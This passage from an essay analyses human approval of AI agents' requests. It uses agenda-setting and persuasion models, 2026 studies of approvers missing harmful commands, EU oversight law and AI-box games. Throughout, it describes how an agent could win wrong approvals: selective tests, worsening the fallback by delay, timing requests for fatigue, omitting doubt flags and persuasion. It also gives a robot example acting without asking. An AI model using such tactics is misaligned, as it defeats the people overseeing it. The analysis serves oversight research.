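The approver can rationally say yes without investigating here only because even a project the approver would not have chosen is at least as good as none. Aghion and Tirole note in passing that if some projects do harm and the approver can verify what the proposer discloses, an uninformed approver can refuse everything until the proposer has ruled out the harmful projects. An engineer guarding a finance archive is usually in that position, so ignorance alone does not oblige the engineer to say yes.

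Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes options and frames trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor's training limits which recommendations the system will make, and that the buyer cannot renegotiate those limits. Some of the real authority may therefore belong to the vendor.

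### One proposal, take it or leave it

Even an engineer who knows everything the agent knows is at a disadvantage if only the agent can propose actions. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this exclusive power to propose in local referendums, where a school board or a similar body proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect. In the model, the proposer, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters prefer and cannot change the fallback.

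The same reasoning works for one approver and a single number. Suppose the number measures how tightly the archive is locked down, on an arbitrary scale where higher means tighter. The current setting is 10, the engineer thinks 4 would be right, and the agent's ideal is −5. (Here "ideal" means only that the agent tends to request settings closer to −5, perhaps because its developers rewarded finished billing runs.) The engineer judges a setting by its distance from 4. The current setting is 6 away, so the engineer will accept anything from −2 to 10. The agent therefore requests −2, the acceptable setting closest to −5, and the engineer approves it.

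The engineer gains nothing, because the lock was 6 too tight and is now 6 too loose. The agent is now 3 from its ideal instead of 15. This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent approver says yes. Otherwise the agent would ask for something like −1.9.

In general, an approver with ideal $a$ and a fallback $s$ above it accepts everything from $2a-s$ to $s$. The outcome depends heavily on the fallback:

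| Setting if the engineer refuses | Settings the engineer would accept | Outcome | Engineer's distance from 4 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 0 and 0 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 10 | −2 to 10 | −2 | 6 and 6 |
| 13 | −5 to 13 | −5 | 9 and 9 |
| 16 | −8 to 16 | −5 | 12 and 9 |

The worse the fallback, the more the agent can obtain. The engineer benefits only in the last row, where the agent gets its own ideal and has no reason to request anything more extreme.

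Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because a refusal is then less disastrous. They call this result seemingly perverse, and the same could hold for an agent. If the operator lets the agent loosen the archive from 10 to 6 without approval, the fallback becomes 6, the most the agent can get by asking is 2, and the engineer ends up 2 away from the ideal instead of 6. Granting a small, safe permission can thus reduce what an agent obtains through approvals.

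An approval gate may be worse than a referendum because an AI proposer can sometimes change the fallback, whereas the setter in the referendum model cannot. For example, an agent that waits until the invoices are nearly due makes refusal worse for the engineer, which moves the engineer to a lower row of the table.

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the approach places "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. At a gate, the proposer's agenda power depends largely on whether the approver can make a counterproposal. An engineer who can type in 4 and approve that removes this power, but an engineer who can only click yes or no does not.

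Repeated requests are a further concern when the approver is a group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another gets its favourite outcome whatever the original fallback, under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings. The result concerns legislatures, where different majorities can pass different steps. It does not carry over to the engineer in the example above, a single consistent approver who refuses anything below −2 once the setting is there.

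The setter in these models knows exactly what the approver will accept, but an AI agent has to work this out. A less capable agent must leave a margin or risk refusal, while a more capable one can ask for nearly the most it could get. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives some idea of how current language models handle this. Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One of them made the only proposal, which needed all three votes to pass. In one game, the proposer's group would get 41 points and the other two 42 each if the vote failed. The proposer chose a plan worth 77 points to its own group and 33 and 71 to the others, and the representative whose group would get 33 voted no. A plan worth 57, 47 and 50 was available, so the proposer's group got 16 points fewer than it could have.

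Each of the 60 games had two versions, one of which also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. Over both versions, the voters accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. Its representative had asked in every game for a plan that benefited everyone, but could not put that plan to a vote. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain raised successful agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60. More skill at setting the agenda would have helped all three groups here, because the proposer kept missing deals that beat the fallback. The veto mattered too, since in an earlier set of games played by GPT-4.1 under majority rule, 15 of the 24 final offers in games with conflicting interests passed, and every one of them made some group lose points.

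### Honest but selective evidence

Usually the engineer is unsure whether a proposal is safe, and the agent decides what evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender who never lies can still steer a receiver who handles probabilities perfectly and knows the sender's motives. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the full result to a judge.

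Their numbers can also describe an approval gate. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals are safe, and the approver accepts a proposal when at least 50% confident that it is safe. The approver would refuse all 100 with no evidence and accept only the 30 safe ones with a perfect test. The proposer can get more proposals accepted by choosing a weaker test that all the safe proposals and three in seven of the unsafe ones pass. Then 30 safe and 30 unsafe proposals pass. Each is 50% likely to be safe, so the approver accepts all 60 and is wrong about half of them.

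The approver knows how lenient the test is but has no better response, because refusing the 60 would also be wrong half the time. Over all 100 proposals, the approver makes 70 correct decisions, the same number it would make by refusing everything unread. As with the agenda setter, the proposer gets all the benefit and leaves the approver indifferent.

To get the general formulas, let $p$ be the share of safe proposals and $t$ the confidence the approver requires, with $p<t$. Every safe proposal passes the agent's test, and so does a fraction $x$ of the unsafe ones. The approver accepts a pass if

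$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)x}\ \ge\ t.$$

The agent makes $x$ as large as this allows, so the left side equals $t$. The denominator is the share of proposals that pass, so

$$\text{approval rate} = \frac{p}{t}, \qquad \text{share of approvals that are wrong} = 1-t.$$

No other honest test can do better, because the approver's confidence, averaged over all possible test results, must equal $p$. If the approver accepts a share $A$ of proposals, each with confidence of at least $t$, then $At$ cannot exceed $p$.

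| Confidence required | Approved, of 100 proposals | Wrong approvals, of 100 proposals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 | 1 in 100 |

A 90% threshold suits an approver for whom one wrong approval does as much damage as nine right ones do good. In this model, a stricter threshold blocks no safe proposals, because the agent responds with a stricter test. If good evidence were difficult or impossible to produce, a strict approver would also reject safe proposals.

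By the definition of laundering given earlier, each wrong approval counts as laundering if an ordinary stricter test would have exposed the problem.

In this model, an agent that produces more safe proposals can also win more wrong approvals. Suppose the agent improves and 45 of its 100 proposals are safe instead of 30. At the 50% threshold, it now wins approval for 90, and 45 of those approvals are wrong, up from 30. Wrong approvals keep rising until the share of safe proposals reaches the threshold, when the approver accepts all 100, including 50 unsafe ones. They fall after that. If 80 of the 100 proposals are safe, the approver accepts them all, including the 20 unsafe ones, and the agent has no reason to supply evidence.

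More capable agents may also be better at choosing what to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework to test how well one language model could shift another's stance on a contested claim. Stronger models achieved larger gains, and reinforcement learning made a small model about as persuasive as large ones. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts to check that the receiving models changed their minds in reasonable ways, but that is weaker evidence than persuading the people themselves.

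### When the proposer is not bound by a reporting rule

The 60% figure requires the agent to choose a test before it knows the result, and the approver to know which test it chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered medical trials as a real example, since researchers must record the design before they enrol anyone. The agent does not also have to commit to reporting the result. If the approver knows which test the agent ran and can verify whatever the agent does report, hiding a bad result gains the agent nothing. This is a reason for an approval gate to keep a list of the tests an agent has run, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

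It is debatable whether language models meet the requirement. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that they come close, because training on human preferences fixes in advance how a model will write and rewards text that makes the reader believe the model has complied. Training does fix some policy, but Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the approver knows the policy, and a language model's approver does not.

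The figure $p/t$ is still useful as an upper limit. They prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs. An AI that is not bound to a rule for choosing its messages therefore cannot exceed $p/t$ if the approver correctly understands how it chooses them. The limit no longer holds if the approver misunderstands this. For example, if the approver believes that only safe proposals pass a test that every proposal in fact passes, the AI gets all 100 approved.

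Frechette (2017) sorts the three classic models by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender commits to a rule. The last column of the table below applies each model to the gate with 30 safe proposals and a 50% threshold.

| Model | Messages verifiable | Proposer committed to a rule | Approved, of 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | No | Yes | 60 |
| Cheap talk | No | No | 0 |
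| Disclosure, where the agent can prove only "safe" or "unsafe" | Yes | No | 30 |
| Disclosure, where the agent can prove finer statements | Yes | No | 30 to 60 |

Cheap talk is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, in which, as Kamenica and Gentzkow describe it, the sender can send any message without penalty, whatever the facts are. If the agent always wants a yes, it would attach any words that produced one to every proposal, so those words would carry no information. The approver would then have only the 30% to go on and would refuse every proposal.

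The agent's recommendations become informative once the agent and the approver share some interests. Suppose the agent wants approval for the 30 safe proposals and for 20 of the 70 unsafe ones, but would rather not carry out the other 50. A proposal it recommends is then 60% likely to be safe. An approver who requires at least a 50% chance of safety should follow the recommendations, and will accept 50 proposals, 20 of them unsafe. An approver who requires a 90% chance should ignore the recommendations.

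In the disclosure models of Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both from 1981, the sender must tell the truth but can leave things out. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain why the sender may still reveal everything. A seller with the best product proves its quality because buyers then purchase more. Buyers conclude that any seller who stays silent has something worse, so the seller with the second-best product also prefers to prove its quality, and the same reasoning applies to each lower quality in turn.

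The argument depends on a buyer who can buy a little more or a little less. Titova and Zhang point out that it can fail when the receiver can only say yes or no, as at an approval gate. If a good proposal would be approved anyway, the proposer gains nothing by distinguishing it from a worse one. Suppose an agent can rank its 100 proposals from safest to riskiest and prove statements about the ranking. For each of the first 60, it truthfully states, "this is among the 60 safest". Half of those 60 are safe, which is enough for the approver to say yes to all of them. The agent has done as well as it could have with a binding rule. If it could prove only whether a proposal was safe or unsafe, it would prove which ones were safe and the approver would refuse the rest.

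A more capable agent can probably prove more specific statements, which in this example helps the agent and not the approver. But the approver can also influence the outcome, since full disclosure is an equilibrium too. If the agent expects the approver to refuse any proposal not proven safe, it will prove that the 30 safe ones are safe. The convention of refusing vague statements has to exist before the requests arrive.

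An approver can usually check some claims but not others. *Verification Required* (2026) models this as a game for language models, with a limited budget for checks. If a perfect check catches a lie, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. This penalty might not deter much at a yes/no gate, because an agent with an unsafe proposal that the approver would otherwise refuse has nothing to lose by lying, unless a lie also counts against its later requests.

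### A ceiling on what the approver gains

An approver who keeps consulting a misaligned AI presumably hopes to learn something from it. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculated how much the approver could learn. In their model, the facts are a string of $n$ ones and zeros. The AI sees the whole string, while the human knows only how likely each string is. The human wants to guess as many digits correctly as possible, and the AI wants the human to guess "1" as often as possible. At a gate, each digit would be a proposal, and a 1 would mean that the proposal is safe. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the AI commits to a rule that the human knows.

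Let $R_0$ be the number of correct guesses the human expects without the AI, and $R_{\max}$ the most the human can expect when the AI uses a rule that is best for the AI. Then

$$R_{\max} \le \frac{n+R_0}{2}.$$

The human can therefore close at most half the gap between guessing alone and getting everything right. Since the human gets at least half the digits right alone, the AI can improve the result by a factor of at most 3/2.

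If the digits are statistically independent, the human gains nothing from the AI's message. With ten unrelated proposals, each 30% likely to be safe, an approver who refuses them all expects seven correct decisions, and still expects seven after hearing from the AI. The general bound allows 8.5. Links between proposals help the approver, because the AI sends one message about all of them and cannot always distort each digit separately. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-digit example in which the human's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of 39/31. The highest possible factor is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2.

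These are upper limits for an approver who weighs all mistakes equally and listens to one AI. The calculation assumes that the AI sees everything and finds its best rule, so a more capable AI would not change the limits. A weaker AI might not find that rule, because related problems with many linked decisions are computationally hard. The approver might then learn more than the AI intended.

### When the AI and the human want the same thing

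Harm can also get past a human overseer when there is no conflict of interest. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. This is looser than an approval gate because the human cannot stop an action the AI takes without asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information. The human and the AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows how much each outcome matters, and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is.

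Tong's example is a warehouse robot that plans to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The action is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The operator puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30%, which makes the action worth $0.7\times 430-0.3\times 840=+49$. The operator would intervene only if the chance were above $430/1270$, or about 34%. The robot's cameras show that the bracket is broken. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and an operator who relies on the average would let the robot go ahead. So the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls into the aisle.

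The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer the hazard from the request and stop the action. The robot does not know whether this operator would want the action stopped, but asking is worthwhile if the chance is above $100/840$, about 12%. In the example the chance is 50%, and the convention gains an average of 96 points per round over never asking. Without this convention, the operator can still learn over time, either from accidents or from a robot that keeps asking until the operator's beliefs adjust.

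At an approval gate, the agent must ask about every action it lacks permission for, so a request alone doesn't show that the agent has doubts. The agent could instead flag only the requests it has doubts about. This works if the agent shares the approver's aims, but a misaligned agent would leave the flag off, and an approver used to the convention would be reassured by its absence.

In Tong's game, the average result can get worse when hazards become rarer. If the chance of a bad bracket were 40%, an operator who relies on averages would stop any action the robot asked about, and the robot would ask whenever it found a hazard. For an operator with these values, the average result would be $0.6\times 430-0.4\times 100=+218$. When the chance falls to 30%, the same operator stops intervening, the robot stops asking, and the average drops to +49. With the shared convention, the operator acts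 on the request instead of the average, so whether asking is worthwhile does not depend on how common hazards are.

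## How often human approvers catch a harmful request

The approver in those models reads every request and reasons correctly about it. Real approvers are often busy with something else, and in 2026 several groups measured how many harmful requests they let through.

### One dangerous prompt in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest controlled experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the coding agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands when prompted. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

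The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, because the testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed. The 116 commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, since the testers refused about 5% of those and about 15% of the rest.

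Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention from answering one prompt after another. Part of the drop could also occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code and the machine were not theirs and a wrong click would not have destroyed their own data. People guarding their own work might well catch more than 13.6%, though it's hard to say how much more. The comparison with the check is also incomplete, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the check refused in this experiment.

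Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in the result. By its own figures, business customers who use the check ship about 25% more pull requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's earlier figures for real traffic, in which the check wrongly flagged 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, somewhat worse than the 11% missed here. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily believed that the check works better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but he pointed out that 11% still gets past it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

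### Approvals in everyday use

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate doesn't show how often users catch harmful requests. If 3% of requests were harmful, someone who refused exactly those would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 3% at random.

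The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, so people do read some of what an agent sends them. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about what they want.

However, people probably reject most plans for reasons other than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may simply be rarer, but developers seem to step in mostly to correct the agent's understanding of the task.

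Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval with the harm under the automated check. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the 10-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check.

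Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so neither measures the risk in an ordinary session. The grader was a model. The comparison was not randomized, so the difference could exist only because users kept manual approval for their riskier work. The result agrees with the experiment and comes from real projects, but it is weaker evidence.

Many users stop answering prompts. In 290 reports of agents mishandling files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

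### People who were looking for threats

Approvers do much better when they expect trouble. In a browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are malicious. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. How often players missed a threat depended heavily on how it looked:

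| Kind of command | Missed |
|---|---|
| Openly destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Of the 37 threats, players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project lists under the name "analyze", and in the game that script also sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran unknown code.

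Players also blocked safe commands. They caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but they did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands in only 20.8% of plays. They refused a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time.

These players had chosen to play a threat-spotting game that had drawn attention on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Their choice to play and the high share of threats should make their scores better than those of people at work. The clock probably lowered their scores, although the game's author argues that pressure to ship software has a similar effect.

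Two smaller experiments had no countdown. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario the user has told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send that auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine. Each of four groups saw a different kind of prompt:

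| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

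Most of the improvement came with the added information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people and the difference between the last two rows could be zero. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, both prompts did equally well, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching ones. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

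Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might be glad that somebody called the airport. More worryingly, participants reported a high degree of control in all three permission systems Yan tested, although the systems blocked only about 40% to 60% of the overreach. Fewer prompts did not help either. In one system, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to participants, who still approved 46.1% of the overreach.

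The experiments define harm too differently for an exact comparison, but they can be set side by side:

| Study | Who decided | How common harmful requests were | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | People outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
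| scalex.dev | Players of a game | About 1 in 3 | About 66% |

Approvers scored lowest in the only experiment in which harmful requests were rare and nobody had told them to look for any. Real approval work is usually like that, so the other three figures probably overstate how often approvers catch harmful requests in practice.

Skimming may even be a reasonable choice. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt that stated the consequence took about 17 seconds longer than the short one and cut unsafe approvals by about 31 percentage points. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, an approver would spend nearly 5 extra hours per harmful request, or about 15 hours per harmful approval avoided. That time is worth spending if the request would open a finance archive, but not if it would only damage a scratch copy of some code. The 15-hour estimate holds only if people stay as alert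 when harm is rare as they were when half the requests were unsafe.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

A pull request gives the approver more time than a permission prompt, but also far more to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-generated code. Half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

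Many of the developers who carefully reviewed generated code still approved permission prompts without close review. Overall, 64% of the developers often did so for at least one type of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

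Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers suggest that some developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt it instead of studying each request. The answers are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible.

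In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The practitioners were willing to review AI-written pull requests that had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for the code later. Rahman and colleagues call the work that falls to the reviewer when these are missing "reviewability debt". They also cite research on code repositories which found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. When people do review such code, they don't seem to approve it without scrutiny. Another analysis cited in the paper found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

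Reviewers may be least likely to notice serious problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated descriptions of ways an agent can fail the person who gave it a task, and they considered the more severe failures harder to notice. The ratings reflect users' opinions and don't test whether they would notice a failure. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to spot than people who had only read the description.

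*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the companies' own reports that staff at leading AI laboratories review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Staff at these laboratories are monitoring work already under way, not approving each action before it happens. No laboratory seems to have published a test of how many bad transcripts its human reviewers catch.

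### Inattention and persuasion

Nearly all the false approvals in these experiments came from inattention or missing information. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor changed the command, and nobody argued for it. Yan worded the prompts to describe each action without recommending approval. The agent in the game came closer to persuasion, because it introduced the most-missed command with a reassuring remark that the tool was already part of the project. But the command looks routine even without the remark, so the remark may have made no difference.

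The results therefore mostly show what a proposer can get approved without trying to influence the approver. A proposer that was trying could argue for its request, and these experiments don't measure how well that would work. It could also exploit inattention, for example by holding back a risky request until the approver had answered fifty others.

The remedies differ as well. Shorter sessions and fewer prompts may help an engineer who has stopped reading, but they would do little for one who closely reads the agent's three sentences about the billing job and finds them convincing.

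### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A tired approver can recover with a break, but rebuilding a lost skill takes longer. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch it and step in when it fails. But the routine work had kept that person in practice and aware of what the system was doing, so better automation leaves the operator less prepared for the rare cases that need one.

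Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to approval gates and summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge a request, an approver has to understand the task, remember what the agent has done so far and foresee what might follow. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, but the agent now does that work. Experienced staff get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn enough to judge the agent. The approver also becomes more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

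Training on approvals could create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including whether users approve. If a tired approver accepts anything fluent, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make later approvers even less attentive. The agent would then have learned to persuade people to approve its requests, even if no developer intended this.

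The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have documented automation bias in many settings. The claim that AI agents erode skill relies more on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not show it happening. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within single sessions, so it supports the claim about fatigue but has no bearing on the claim about skill.

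Some object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize one step of a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept this in part, but argue that explanations use up attention that is already short and can also create undue trust. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports both sides, since the fuller prompts greatly reduced unsafe approvals but also raised participants' reported workload from 27 to about 44 on a 100-point scale.

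Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the approver catches them. An operator could then measure how its own approvers perform, which it cannot do from a 97% approval rate. They acknowledge that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results against staff.

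### What the law asks of the approver

The EU's AI Act recognizes that a human in the loop may do nothing useful. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

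These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some hiring and credit scoring systems. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 14 will usually not cover an engineer who approves a coding agent's commands.

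The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The developers who knew about security incidents and still approved more actions without close review support this argument, although knowing about incidents is different from knowing about automation bias.

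Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, as Secure Privacy words it. Guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) add that an organization cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

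Neither article sets a minimum share of bad decisions that the human must catch, and the power to refuse doesn't guarantee that the human will catch many. All 1,053 of Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous command, but 910 approved it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* relays an example from the EU's data protection supervisor. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidance and pressure from their organizations often kept them from doing so effectively.

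A person in that position can still be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, because the human nearest the failure can shield the automated system and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Approval gates make it easy to blame someone because they attach a name to every action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or had stopped thinking of as their own. If the finance archive leaks, the log will record that the engineer granted the access, but not how many other prompts the engineer had answered that night.

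## Whether more capable AI is better at winning approval for wrong proposals

In the approval experiments of 2026, hardly anyone argued for the harmful request. An older worry in AI safety is about an AI that does argue. In the usual story, the AI runs on a sealed computer and can only exchange text with a human gatekeeper, who can let it out but has resolved not to. The AI can affect the outside world only through the gatekeeper. An approval gate has the same structure, although the agent usually asks for much less than being let out.

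In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the story into a game. He played the AI in a text chat lasting at least two hours, and the gatekeeper was a volunteer who doubted that any argument would work. Yudkowsky persuaded the first two gatekeepers to let him out, then won one of three later games played for higher stakes. The players agreed to keep the conversations private, so outsiders don't know which arguments worked.

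Five games between humans aren't enough to estimate how often a machine would succeed, and a gatekeeper may give in more easily when letting the "AI" out harms nobody. But the games are evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse is safe from persuasion by text. Later anecdotes add little. For example, a comment under the post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* mentions a member of the forum LessWrong whom an AI persuaded in January 2023, after the member had prompted it to play a girlfriend.

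Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom treated the idea more formally in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They studied an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Because people act on its answers, an oracle can have much authority without any permissions.

### Approval as a training reward

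Ordinary training can make a model good at winning approval, even if the model has no plan to escape. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a merely convincing one, this process rewards convincing answers whether or not they are true.

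A little algebra shows what the model gains from each. Let $q$ be the share of its outputs that are correct, $a$ the rate at which people approve correct outputs, and $b$ the rate at which they approve wrong ones. Then

$$\text{approval} = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If the model becomes correct 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If it stays at 50% but its wrong outputs become more convincing, so that people approve half of them, approval rises to 65%. With these invented numbers, a ten-point increase in approval of wrong outputs raises overall approval slightly more than a ten-point increase in correctness. The gain from being correct more often is proportional to the difference between the approval rates for correct and wrong outputs, so it shrinks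 as people become less able to tell them apart.

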